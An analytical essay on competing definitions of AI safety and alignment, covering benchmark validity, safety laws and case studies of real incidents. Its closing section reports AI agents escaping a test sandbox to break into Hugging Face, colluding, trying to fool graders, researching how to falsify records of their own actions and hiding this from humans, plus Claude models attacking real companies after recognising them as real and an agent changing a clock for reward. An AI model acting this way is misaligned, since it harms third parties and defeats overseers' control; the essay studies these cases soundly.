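If the severity s is infinite, the risk R is infinite whenever the probability p is above zero. Reducing the chance of extinction from one in ten to one in a billion wouldn't change the calculated risk, and no AI with the slightest chance of causing extinction could count as safe. Feakins and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that the British rule eases it. The rule doesn't help if the severity is infinite, because any further reduction in probability would have infinite benefit, and no cost could be disproportionate to that. People could avoid the problem by giving extinction a very large but finite severity, or by setting a maximum probability that no benefit can justify exceeding, but somebody would have to choose the number in either case.

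It also matters who decides what risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues say that affected groups such as regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but that a "risk owner" is responsible for accepting it. For a car maker, industry standards limit what the owner may accept. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) doesn't yet have comparable standards. A company that accepts a small risk of catastrophe accepts it for everyone else too.

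Fearnley and Habli call the engineers' definition dominant but not the only one in their field, and say that it grew out of discussions among customers, regulators, insurers and professional societies. Its form is stable, but the list of harms it covers can change. Environmental damage has become more important to safety assessments over time, and the concept creep that Fearnley and Habli describe could add more harms. Someone could add every harm that Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about and keep the rest of the definition. The two proposals are compatible in any case, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini define which research belongs to a field and the engineers define when a system is safe.

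### Meeting the specification is not enough

Many safety engineers think that AI developers confuse safety with a system doing what its makers intended. Khlaaf (2023) made this criticism in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The paper distinguishes system requirements, which state what people want a system to do, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it may cause, even when it does what people want.

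Her example is a self-driving car whose system requirement is to move into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross into another lane if this would make any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still force motorcyclists off the road. Khlaaf regards value alignment as a kind of system requirement, because it expresses what people want from the machine. In her view, good values don't replace a risk assessment, because well-intentioned designs can have dangers that nobody has looked for.

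Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) renewed the criticism in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that many current approaches to AI safety, including alignment, "confuse safety and improving functionality". Accidents can happen even when every component follows its specification, because the danger comes from how the components, the people and the organisation interact. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it told regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military tanker. That was not evidence of safety in the airliner, where the subsystem differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

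For Kroll and colleagues, a model's score on a test of "safety" or "alignment" is like the tanker's record, because it describes one component. They consider such properties necessary for responsible design, but not enough to establish that the whole system is safe. Feakins and colleagues make a related complaint that, before a release, AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test their planes too, but they also base their argument for a plane's safety on decisions they made throughout its design.

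*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, helps explain how the confusion arose. It reports that a common definition of alignment refers to an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but that scientists still largely don't know what goals or values today's systems have, if any. In practice, much safety research therefore takes alignment to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A researcher who works on this every day under the name of AI safety could easily come to think that safety means intended behaviour.

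The engineers are right that it isn't. Their criticism is less fair to people who treat alignment as one means to safety. If the hazard is an AI that escapes its makers' control, getting it to behave as intended reduces the risk, just as brakes are safety equipment even though they aren't enough to make a car safe. Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about the dangers of hypothetical future systems, but this doesn't follow from their point about specifications, since an AI takeover could also result from components and organisations interacting in ways nobody planned.

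They add that people can reduce risk but never "solve" safety, and Großmann likewise calls AI safety an ongoing challenge. But someone could accept that no AI system will stay safe without constant attention and still hold that "safe" has one permanent definition, just as a kitchen needs regular cleaning even though the meaning of "clean" stays the same.

### Aligned but unsafe, and safe but not aligned

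If the car in Khlaaf's example changes lanes exactly when its owner wants and endangers motorcyclists as it does so, it is aligned with its owner but unsafe for everyone around it.

A system can also be safe without being aligned. Suppose a company wants a warehouse robot to sort parcels by destination, but the robot has learned to sort them by colour. It works slowly behind a strong fence and stops whenever somebody opens the gate. The robot isn't aligned with what anyone wants, but it is very unlikely to injure anyone, so it is safe by the engineers' definition.

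Harm can also build up slowly from decisions that each do what people asked for. Großmann cites research by Ensign and colleagues on software that predicts where police should patrol. Police who go to an area observe more crime there, so the software sends more of them, and they observe still more. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Each day's patrols may match what the department requested, while one neighbourhood gets far more policing than its crime rate justifies. Whether this makes the software unsafe depends on which harms count. It may not injure anyone or damage property, so an engineer using the traditional list of harms could call it safe, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini would want safety researchers to study it.

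Even an AI with good morals might be unsafe. *Safe AI and moral AI* calls an AI safe if its behaviour doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans, and treats this as conceptually independent of whether the AI follows a plausible morality. Many people accept some form of utilitarianism, for example, but an AI that strictly maximised total welfare might kill one patient to save five others with his organs. A utilitarian could reply that this harm was justified and therefore not "undue", but the patient would still have good reason to prefer an AI that didn't strictly maximise welfare.

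Alignment would imply safety if its target included posing no unacceptable risk to anybody. The car that endangers motorcyclists would then not be aligned, but the sorting robot would still be safe without being aligned. A developer who used the word this way would have to remember that "aligned" now covers two claims, and that evidence for one, such as a thousand satisfied car owners, doesn't show that motorcyclists are safe.

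## Can a test or a law settle what counts as aligned or safe?

A company that has to decide whether to release a model before everyone agrees on what "safe" means can run a test and call the model safe if it passes. A legislature can write a definition into a statute and leave the courts to apply it. Either method produces a decision, but people can still ask whether the test or the statute identified what they cared about.

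### From a concept to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. To test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, for example, developers might write a few hundred such requests, mark each answer as a refusal or not, and report the percentage refused. They have to decide which requests to include, how to mark an answer that refuses and then helps anyway, and whether a request for an insulting joke counts as much as one for bomb-making instructions.

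Psychologists call the attribute behind a score a construct, and a score has construct validity if it measures that attribute. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the benchmark HarmBench, examines whether the attribute behind its scores exists and whether that attribute alone determines models' answers. A model might refuse one request because it recognises the danger and another because it reacts to an alarming word. If so, the percentage refused may not measure any single thing. The audit focuses on refusal because "safety" is too broad to examine manageably in this way. Yet HELM Safety, a well-known suite, averages five benchmark results into one number, which people often treat as a measure of safety.

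*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several parts of validity. The requests should cover the relevant dangers. The score should agree with other tests of refusal and differ from tests of something else, such as general knowledge. It should also predict what the chatbot does in real use. A benchmark can give the same result every time and still meet none of these requirements.

Many people who build benchmarks don't check what their benchmarks measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, on safety and other subjects. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half relied on a contested definition of what they were testing or gave none, and that slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured the right thing. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

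*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes how researchers vet a benchmark for an alignment failure before accepting it. They read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers. They check that the answer key is correct, that the benchmark differs from others for the same failure, that the model is misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question, and that the test takes no more than about half an hour. These checks can expose a bad test of sycophancy, for example, but they can't show whether sycophancy is part of what people mean by misalignment.

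### The safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to find out what safety benchmarks measure. The researchers suspected that many of them measured a model's general capability. If so, a company could pass off a bigger model as progress on safety.

The researchers gave each model a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the weighted sum of the results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, and minus 100 per cent means the reverse.

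| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
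| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They also found that a warning from a benchmark's designers doesn't prevent misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions with clear answers, which its designers included only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Developers such as Google DeepMind still reported results on those questions as a safety measure.

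Sometimes the problem is in the formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Let *c* be its stated confidence and *p* the proportion of answers it gets right at that confidence. A common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts, each averaged over the model's answers:

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The Brier score has two parts, and a lower score is better. The first part measures calibration, and the second shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. A model that is 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 95 per cent sure and right 95 per cent of the time scores about 0.05. The second model gets a much better score even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent, whereas a measure based on the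 first part alone correlated at 20.1 per cent.

Ren and colleagues define AI safety, for machine learning research, as a set of goals that measurement can separate from general progress in capability. This definition suits a funder who wants to pay for work that wouldn't happen anyway, but it is less suitable for a patient. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes about medicines, they endanger fewer people, even if the improvement didn't come from safety research. A high correlation between a benchmark's scores and general capability also doesn't show that the benchmark measures *only* capability, just as height and weight are correlated but different.

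The definition also doesn't quite match their own verdicts. They approve of the weapons benchmark, although its correlation is further from zero than any other in the table, because greater capability makes the score worse, so nobody could use a bigger model to fake progress. So they want a safety benchmark's score not to improve just because models become more capable.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove a safety benchmark is good. How often a model uses the letter "e" might be unrelated to capability, but it would also be unrelated to safety. To explain why a safety benchmark should measure sycophancy and not the letter "e", someone has to argue that sycophancy does harm. Ren and colleagues call arguments of this kind "dubious" and want to replace them with measurement, but people need such arguments to decide what to measure.

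They also did not offer a final definition. They call safety properties "not static concepts" and expect the list to change as models improve. For instance, some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something distinct from capability, but their scores now mostly rise with it. Under their definition, a topic can stop counting as AI safety even if everyone's view of what is harmful stays the same.

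### What later studies found

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but later work supports much of it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. They checked whether benchmarks labelled as measuring the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge mostly did. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the agreement varied widely and was often near zero or negative. A company could therefore choose a bias benchmark on which its model does well.

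Some benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. In a typical question from BBQ, a bias test, the model reads that Maria and John go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new commercial model.

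Benchmarks that used another language model as the judge also tended to agree with one another, and sharing a judge predicted agreement better than sharing a concept did. The main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

The disagreement among safety benchmarks is harder to interpret. Some may be bad tests, but Desai and colleagues point out that a good measure can also combine things that don't correlate with each other. The Apgar score for newborn babies adds up marks for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A baby can do well on one and badly on another, and the total is still useful. Safety may be a similar combination, but doctors agree on what goes into the Apgar score and give each item up to two points, while people who study AI disagree about both the items and the weights.

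For example, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found a strong tendency for models that ranked high on one kind of test to rank low on the other. Someone who wants a single safety score has to decide how many harmless requests a chatbot may refuse for each harmful one it refuses. More data would show how steep this trade-off is, but wouldn't settle which balance counts as safe.

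### From a score to a risk

Even a valid refusal score would not measure risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Just 38 per cent of the benchmarks based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

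Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse by how often people really make such requests. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, using its refusal rates on one benchmark and a collection of real conversations. They print results for the last two categories that don't follow from their own formula, so the final column here is recalculated from their figures:

| Category | Requests refused | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
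|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,010 |

Violence is the model's weakest category when measured by refusal rate, but nearly six times as many requests for sexual content get through. Someone who also considered severity might rank violence as the worst, since one useful answer to a person planning an attack could do more harm than thousands of explicit stories. All three rankings use the same facts about the model, and each could be called a safety ranking.

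The choice also affects comparisons between models. In a trial benchmark, Yu and colleagues estimated how much harm chatbots might do to American teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5 per cent of cases, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent choosing between the two would have little reason to care about that difference, but a public health official might, because the official is concerned with harm across everyone who uses a model.

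*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports growing recognition that safety is a property of systems at least as much as of models. Starting from a similar idea, Khlaaf wants developers to borrow the self-driving car industry's "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a car is supposed to work. A developer could then claim that a model is safe for summarising letters in a housing office, and an auditor could look for hazards there. Without such limits, in her view, a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess its safety.

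### What passing a test can prove

Even if everyone accepted a definition and a matching test, a model could pass the test without meeting the definition. If a model gives no bad answer in *n* independent trials, then with 95 per cent confidence its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials the rate could still be one in a thousand, or a thousand failures a day for a service that handles a million conversations a day. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Großmann cites a study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of how researchers run evaluations refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. A model may therefore score better because it knows about tests.

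A mathematical proof would avoid sampling, but Großmann reports results by Agarwal that limit what can be proved. For simple neural networks, deciding whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. For systems that can carry out any computation, no general method can exist. These are worst-case results, so engineers may still prove things about particular systems in restricted settings. The results limit our ability to know whether a system is aligned but leave open what alignment is, just as a disease can have a precise definition even if a doctor can't tell whether a patient has it.

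### The developers' working definitions

Companies and their auditors also need to decide what to call a particular behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment in its models. According to Großmann, both this framework and METR's August 2026 report count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it does harm.

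That is a sensible choice for a reporting system. Airlines report near misses so that faults can be found before anybody gets hurt. But an auditor can't apply the definition by looking only at results. The auditor also has to know what the agent was allowed to do, to decide whether an act was unauthorised, and compare what the agent said with what it had reason to believe, to decide whether it was deceptive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to form their own view of what the agents had done.

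"Unintended" is the loosest of the three words, since an assistant's user and its developer can intend different things.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude defines a model as "broadly safe" if it doesn't undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the present period of development. Anthropic asks separately for good ethics and real helpfulness, so a model could be safe in this sense and still treat people badly, as long as it let humans watch and correct it.

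The letter to the tenant shows the difference. The landlord authorised the letter, it deceives nobody, and the assistant did what he intended. The assistant therefore isn't misaligned by the test that Großmann attributes to OpenAI and METR, unless the developer meant it to refuse. It is also broadly safe in Anthropic's sense. But it might fall short of the constitution's ethical principles, which require Claude to consider people other than its user. In the experiment with organisations of several models, Shen and colleagues measured alignment by how well the results followed those principles. By that measure, the letter could make the assistant less aligned.

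### What the law defines

Legislators often avoid defining "safe" or "aligned". They define a risk or an event and attach duties to it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions alignment in its preamble, which explains the law but doesn't create duties. The passage lists risks that need attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It doesn't specify whose intent, and the word "control" suggests the drafters were thinking about systems that escape human direction rather than ones that misread a request.

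The Act's binding articles repeatedly name safety alongside health and fundamental rights. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants can come under the strict rules because it threatens their rights, without anyone having to argue that it is unsafe. The Act therefore covers many of the harms that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want "safety" to include, while using the word in a narrower sense.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, has a narrower target. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological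 or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. An accident that killed 60 people could have met California's threshold but not New York's. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

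The California law also requires developers to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Suppose an agent that prepares a company's accounts skips a required check and hides this from its developer's monitoring system. The agent is misaligned by the definition that Großmann attributes to OpenAI, because it was deceptive, but the California law probably doesn't require its developer to report the incident. The two definitions serve different purposes, since a company wants early warnings about its own models, while a state agency doesn't want thousands of reports of incidents like this.

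ISO/IEC Guide 51, which guides writers of technical standards on how to deal with safety, defined safety in 2014 as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. This definition may outlast most others because it refers to current values, but it leaves open the most disputed question, which is what risks are tolerable.

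The same engineering table can record very different harms, including ones that many people would call ethical questions. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a language model whose answers contain biases that harm some groups more than others. She rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit, leaves a similar gap for alignment. The glossary of its 2025 edition describes misalignment as a tendency to act against human intentions or values, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This fairly describes how people use the word, but an inspector who had to pass or fail a model would still need to know which group's intentions or values to apply.

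### The Blueprint and SB 1047

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that treat safety differently. The first principle of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, non-binding guidance published in 2022, is that people should have safe and effective systems. Wang takes this to mean keeping the risks of ordinary use, including discrimination, at an acceptable level. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, dealt with mass casualties and at least $500 million of damage from very large models. Wang concludes that a model could be safe under either document without being safe under the other.

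A large general-purpose model might reliably refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks, yet wrongly reject many good applicants from poor districts when a letting agency uses it to screen tenants. Its developer would face little risk under SB 1047, because unfair rejections aren't mass casualties. But the agency's system would fail under the Blueprint, because it harms people in the use the agency bought it for.

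Suppose another agency uses a different model, and independent auditors have confirmed that its decisions are accurate and fair. The model also knows enough biology to help a skilled criminal cause an epidemic, and its safeguards are easy to remove. It would be unsafe under SB 1047, but Wang would expect it to satisfy the Blueprint, because the criminal isn't using it in the ordinary way.

The second case is less convincing than the first. Under the Blueprint, developers should also protect people from foreseeable unintended uses, and by now anyone who builds such a model can foresee this one. Wang also makes the first principle look broader than it is, because the Blueprint deals with discrimination mainly under a separate principle. The screening system would still violate the Blueprint, but arguably because it is unfair rather than unsafe.

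The two documents may also differ in scope and not in their definition of safety. A law about fire exits doesn't imply that a building with bad wiring is safe. Someone could support SB 1047 because it dealt with one urgent danger and still want other laws against discrimination. Jha and colleagues similarly warn against confusing distinctions of policy with distinctions of scientific scope. A developer could also satisfy both documents by making a model that treats tenants fairly and doesn't give terrorists useful help.

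Wang's comparison does show the problem with putting "safe" in the title of a document with a limited scope. A developer that complied with SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, could easily have told the public that its model was safe under California law, and the rejected tenants would have had good reason to object.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions. A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models and on mass casualties but mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. He more likely signed it because its duties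 were lighter than because his view of what safety means had changed.

### What a stipulated definition achieves

Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term for something that lets different communities work together because each can understand it in its own way. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "safe" in connection with topics ranging from civil rights to biological weapons, so officials who disagreed about the word could all support the order. But somebody has to choose one meaning before a developer can know whether it has to file a report.

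SB 53's stipulation works well because a developer can plan around the number and a court can apply it, even though nobody thinks that killing 51 people is a different kind of event from killing 50. People accept a fixed voting age for the same reason, although nobody's judgment suddenly improves at that age. Legislators can also change the number, as New York's did when they revised their act, and doing so doesn't mean they were wrong about a concept.

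SB 53's requirement of a single incident is more controversial than its numerical threshold. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people and a hundred of them die, each alone and in a different month, their deaths aren't a catastrophe under the law. A supporter can answer that the law was written for sudden disasters and that medical advice belongs in another statute. The victims' families could accept the definition and still think the legislature had protected people against the wrong thing, just as a researcher can accept a benchmark's score but deny that the benchmark measures safety.

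A stipulated definition can also make this complaint easier to dismiss. Once a law or a popular benchmark exists, developers have a reason to work on what it covers, and they can point to their compliance when someone raises a harm it omits. Yu and colleagues recommend that designers publish what a benchmark excludes and whose values decided what counts as harm, so that users don't mistake a good score for general safety. Only 34 per cent of the benchmarks in their review specified the risks they covered. Lawmakers could likewise mention catastrophes in the title of a statute about them.

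From 2027, a California state department must consider every year whether to recommend updates to the state law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This is a good way to keep up with the technology. But the review doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, so anyone who thinks the law covers the wrong harms will have to persuade the legislature to change it.

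## How does the choice of definition change the verdict on a particular system?

In four cases between April 2025 and September 2026, an AI company's model did something the company had not wanted. In two, AI agents broke into real organisations during tests. In the other two, OpenAI shelved a model before its release and withdrew an update that many users had liked. People who agree about what happened can still judge these systems differently, depending on which definition they use.

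Intent alignment depends on whether a system was trying to do what its operator wanted, and Task Reliability depends on whether it did it. Social Judiciousness depends on the system's effects on social trends. Takeover Avoidance depends on whether the system pursued bad effects in the world, above all by taking control from people. The acceptable-risk definition applies to a whole deployed system. The Safety Conception classifies research, so applying it to a particular system means asking whether research to prevent what happened would be AI safety research.

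### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using the ExploitGym benchmark. It had switched off some usual safeguards to reveal the models' full abilities, and it ran the models as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how the agents escaped and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

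Many of the agents had tasks that they probably couldn't solve. The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly trying to find out how the benchmark would score them, so that they could make a cheat look like an honest solution.

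Under the intent alignment definition, these agents were misaligned because they knew what their operators wanted and did something else. They were instructed to use one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Only a handful considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. An agent that knows its operator would object isn't trying to do what the operator wants, even if it is following another agent's orders. Some may have thought they were following instructions, since they received assignments from other agents and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate. The verdict doesn't apply to every agent, because one recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

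The agents also failed on Task Reliability, since OpenAI wanted to measure what they could do and they tried to falsify the measurement. When a task was impossible, the best answer would have been to say so. The agents worked out early on how to produce the secret text that counts as proof of a solved task, but they held it back because they believed a grader would read their transcripts to see how they had got it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have cheated and received perfect scores. Anyone who defined Task Reliability by the benchmark score would then have had to call them perfectly reliable.

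The agents took control of other people's computers and researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, so they were misaligned by the wording of Takeover Avoidance. It is less clear how closely they resembled the AI that people who fear a takeover have in mind. They wanted to pass a test, and METR found that they were trying to fool an automated grader, not people. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, which doesn't fit the usual picture of an AI determined to survive. But they also put the interests of a group of AI agents above their instructions. METR didn't investigate whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances, which is what a researcher worried about takeover would most like to know.

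The verdict under Social Judiciousness is unclear, because a single break-in isn't a social trend. But OpenAI expects criminals to start attacking companies with groups of cooperating agents. If the criminals got the idea from this incident, the agents involved arguably helped start an undesirable trend.

Research to prevent such break-ins is AI safety research under the Safety Conception. On the acceptable-risk definition, the system was unsafe because Hugging Face bore a risk that it did not know about and had not accepted. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, its staff traced suspicious activity to the benchmark and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

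That verdict applies to the model together with its weak test environment, and the same model might be safer elsewhere. OpenAI found in later tests that such attacks could become over 100 times less likely when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Whether that is enough depends on the starting rate and how many people use the model. If 2 per cent of runs had ended in an attack, a hundredfold drop would still leave 200 attacks in every million runs.

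New facts have already changed one of the verdicts. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had not been explicitly hacking Hugging Face and might not have thought of their work as cheating. If so, they were aligned in Christiano's sense but badly mistaken. METR's findings in August suggested otherwise. The acceptable-risk verdict did not change, because it doesn't depend on what the models believed.

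METR's evidence about what the agents knew is limited. Its investigators checked samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the material. They worried that its summaries were too charitable to the agents, so a better analysis might well lead to a harsher verdict.

OpenAI accepts that its agents were misaligned. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is closer to Task Reliability than to intent alignment. The technical report describes "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", meaning a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. "Outlier" is too mild a word, since OpenAI also reports that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. In one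 training task, an agent had to give a website post a particular time, but its tools couldn't set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

### Anthropic's models and their real targets

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find hidden text. Anthropic's prompt told them that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

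The models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was inside a real company's systems, and carried on. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Its harmful code ran on 15 real systems.
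- An unreleased research model concluded late in its run that its target was real, and stopped.

For most of each run, all three models were aligned in Christiano's sense because they were trying to do what Anthropic wanted, even though they were wrong about where they were. The research model stayed aligned in this sense, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner.

Once Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, a false belief could no longer excuse its actions. Anthropic says that models that knew this and kept going assumed the real company was part of the challenge. But its detailed account mentions that assumption for only two of the four runs and doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued in the other two, so the model looks misaligned in at least those two.

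Mythos 5 is the hardest to judge. If it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it made a mistake. If it accepted a weak argument because the argument let it continue, it wasn't trying very hard to do what Anthropic wanted. It is similarly hard to judge a colleague who avoids questions when he might not like the answers.

The other conceptions depend less on what the models believed. The verdict under Task Reliability is mixed. The models followed a prompt that set no limits on where to look for the text, but Anthropic had wanted to test them on a fictional target. Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own or deliberately trying to escape, so someone who fears a takeover would probably worry less about these incidents than about the one involving Hugging Face. Opus 4.7 is again a doubtful case, because it continued an attack after recognising that the effects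 were real. Social Judiciousness gives no clear verdict here either.

Under the Safety Conception, research on better test environments would count as AI safety research as much as research on better-behaved models. Under the acceptable-risk definition, all three systems were unsafe, including the one whose model stopped, because that model had broken into a company before stopping. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

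Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around a model during a test. The setting was a cause in every case, because no model could have harmed anyone without the open connection. But every model had the same false assurance about the internet, and only one stopped when it saw that its target was real, so the assurance alone can't explain the difference. Differences between the models may not fully explain it either, because each model faced a different scenario, and Anthropic warns against treating the incidents as a controlled comparison. Anthropic plans to tighten controls on test environments and to train models more against going to the lengths that Mythos 5 did.

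The definition still affects who gets the blame. Under intent alignment, a false belief excuses a model, so responsibility passes to whoever gave it the belief. Under the acceptable-risk definition, the model, the prompt and the connection are all part of one system, and whoever runs it has to show that the whole system is safe.

Some of these verdicts could change. Anthropic has been arranging a review by METR, with access to all the transcripts. Mythos 5 would look misaligned if the reviewers found that it had kept doubting it was in a simulation after claiming to be convinced. Opus 4.7 would look more like a model that made a bad mistake if they found that it had believed the company was part of the exercise in all four runs.

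Someone who judged only by results would treat the two companies' agents alike, since both broke into real organisations. But according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report from August, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security, whereas Anthropic put most of the blame on operations. Both companies may be right, because OpenAI's agents defeated the controls around them and knew they had left their task, while Anthropic's went through a connection that somebody had left open.

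### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do.

That one finding is enough for a verdict on Task Reliability, because staying within scope is part of doing a task properly. The model fell short, however well it did the rest of the work. Judging intent alignment also requires knowing *why* the model left its scope, which a count of violations doesn't show. Suppose an assistant told to tidy one folder also deletes files in the next. It may have misunderstood the request, in which case it was aligned and made an error, or it may have understood the limit and ignored it, as the Hugging Face agents did.

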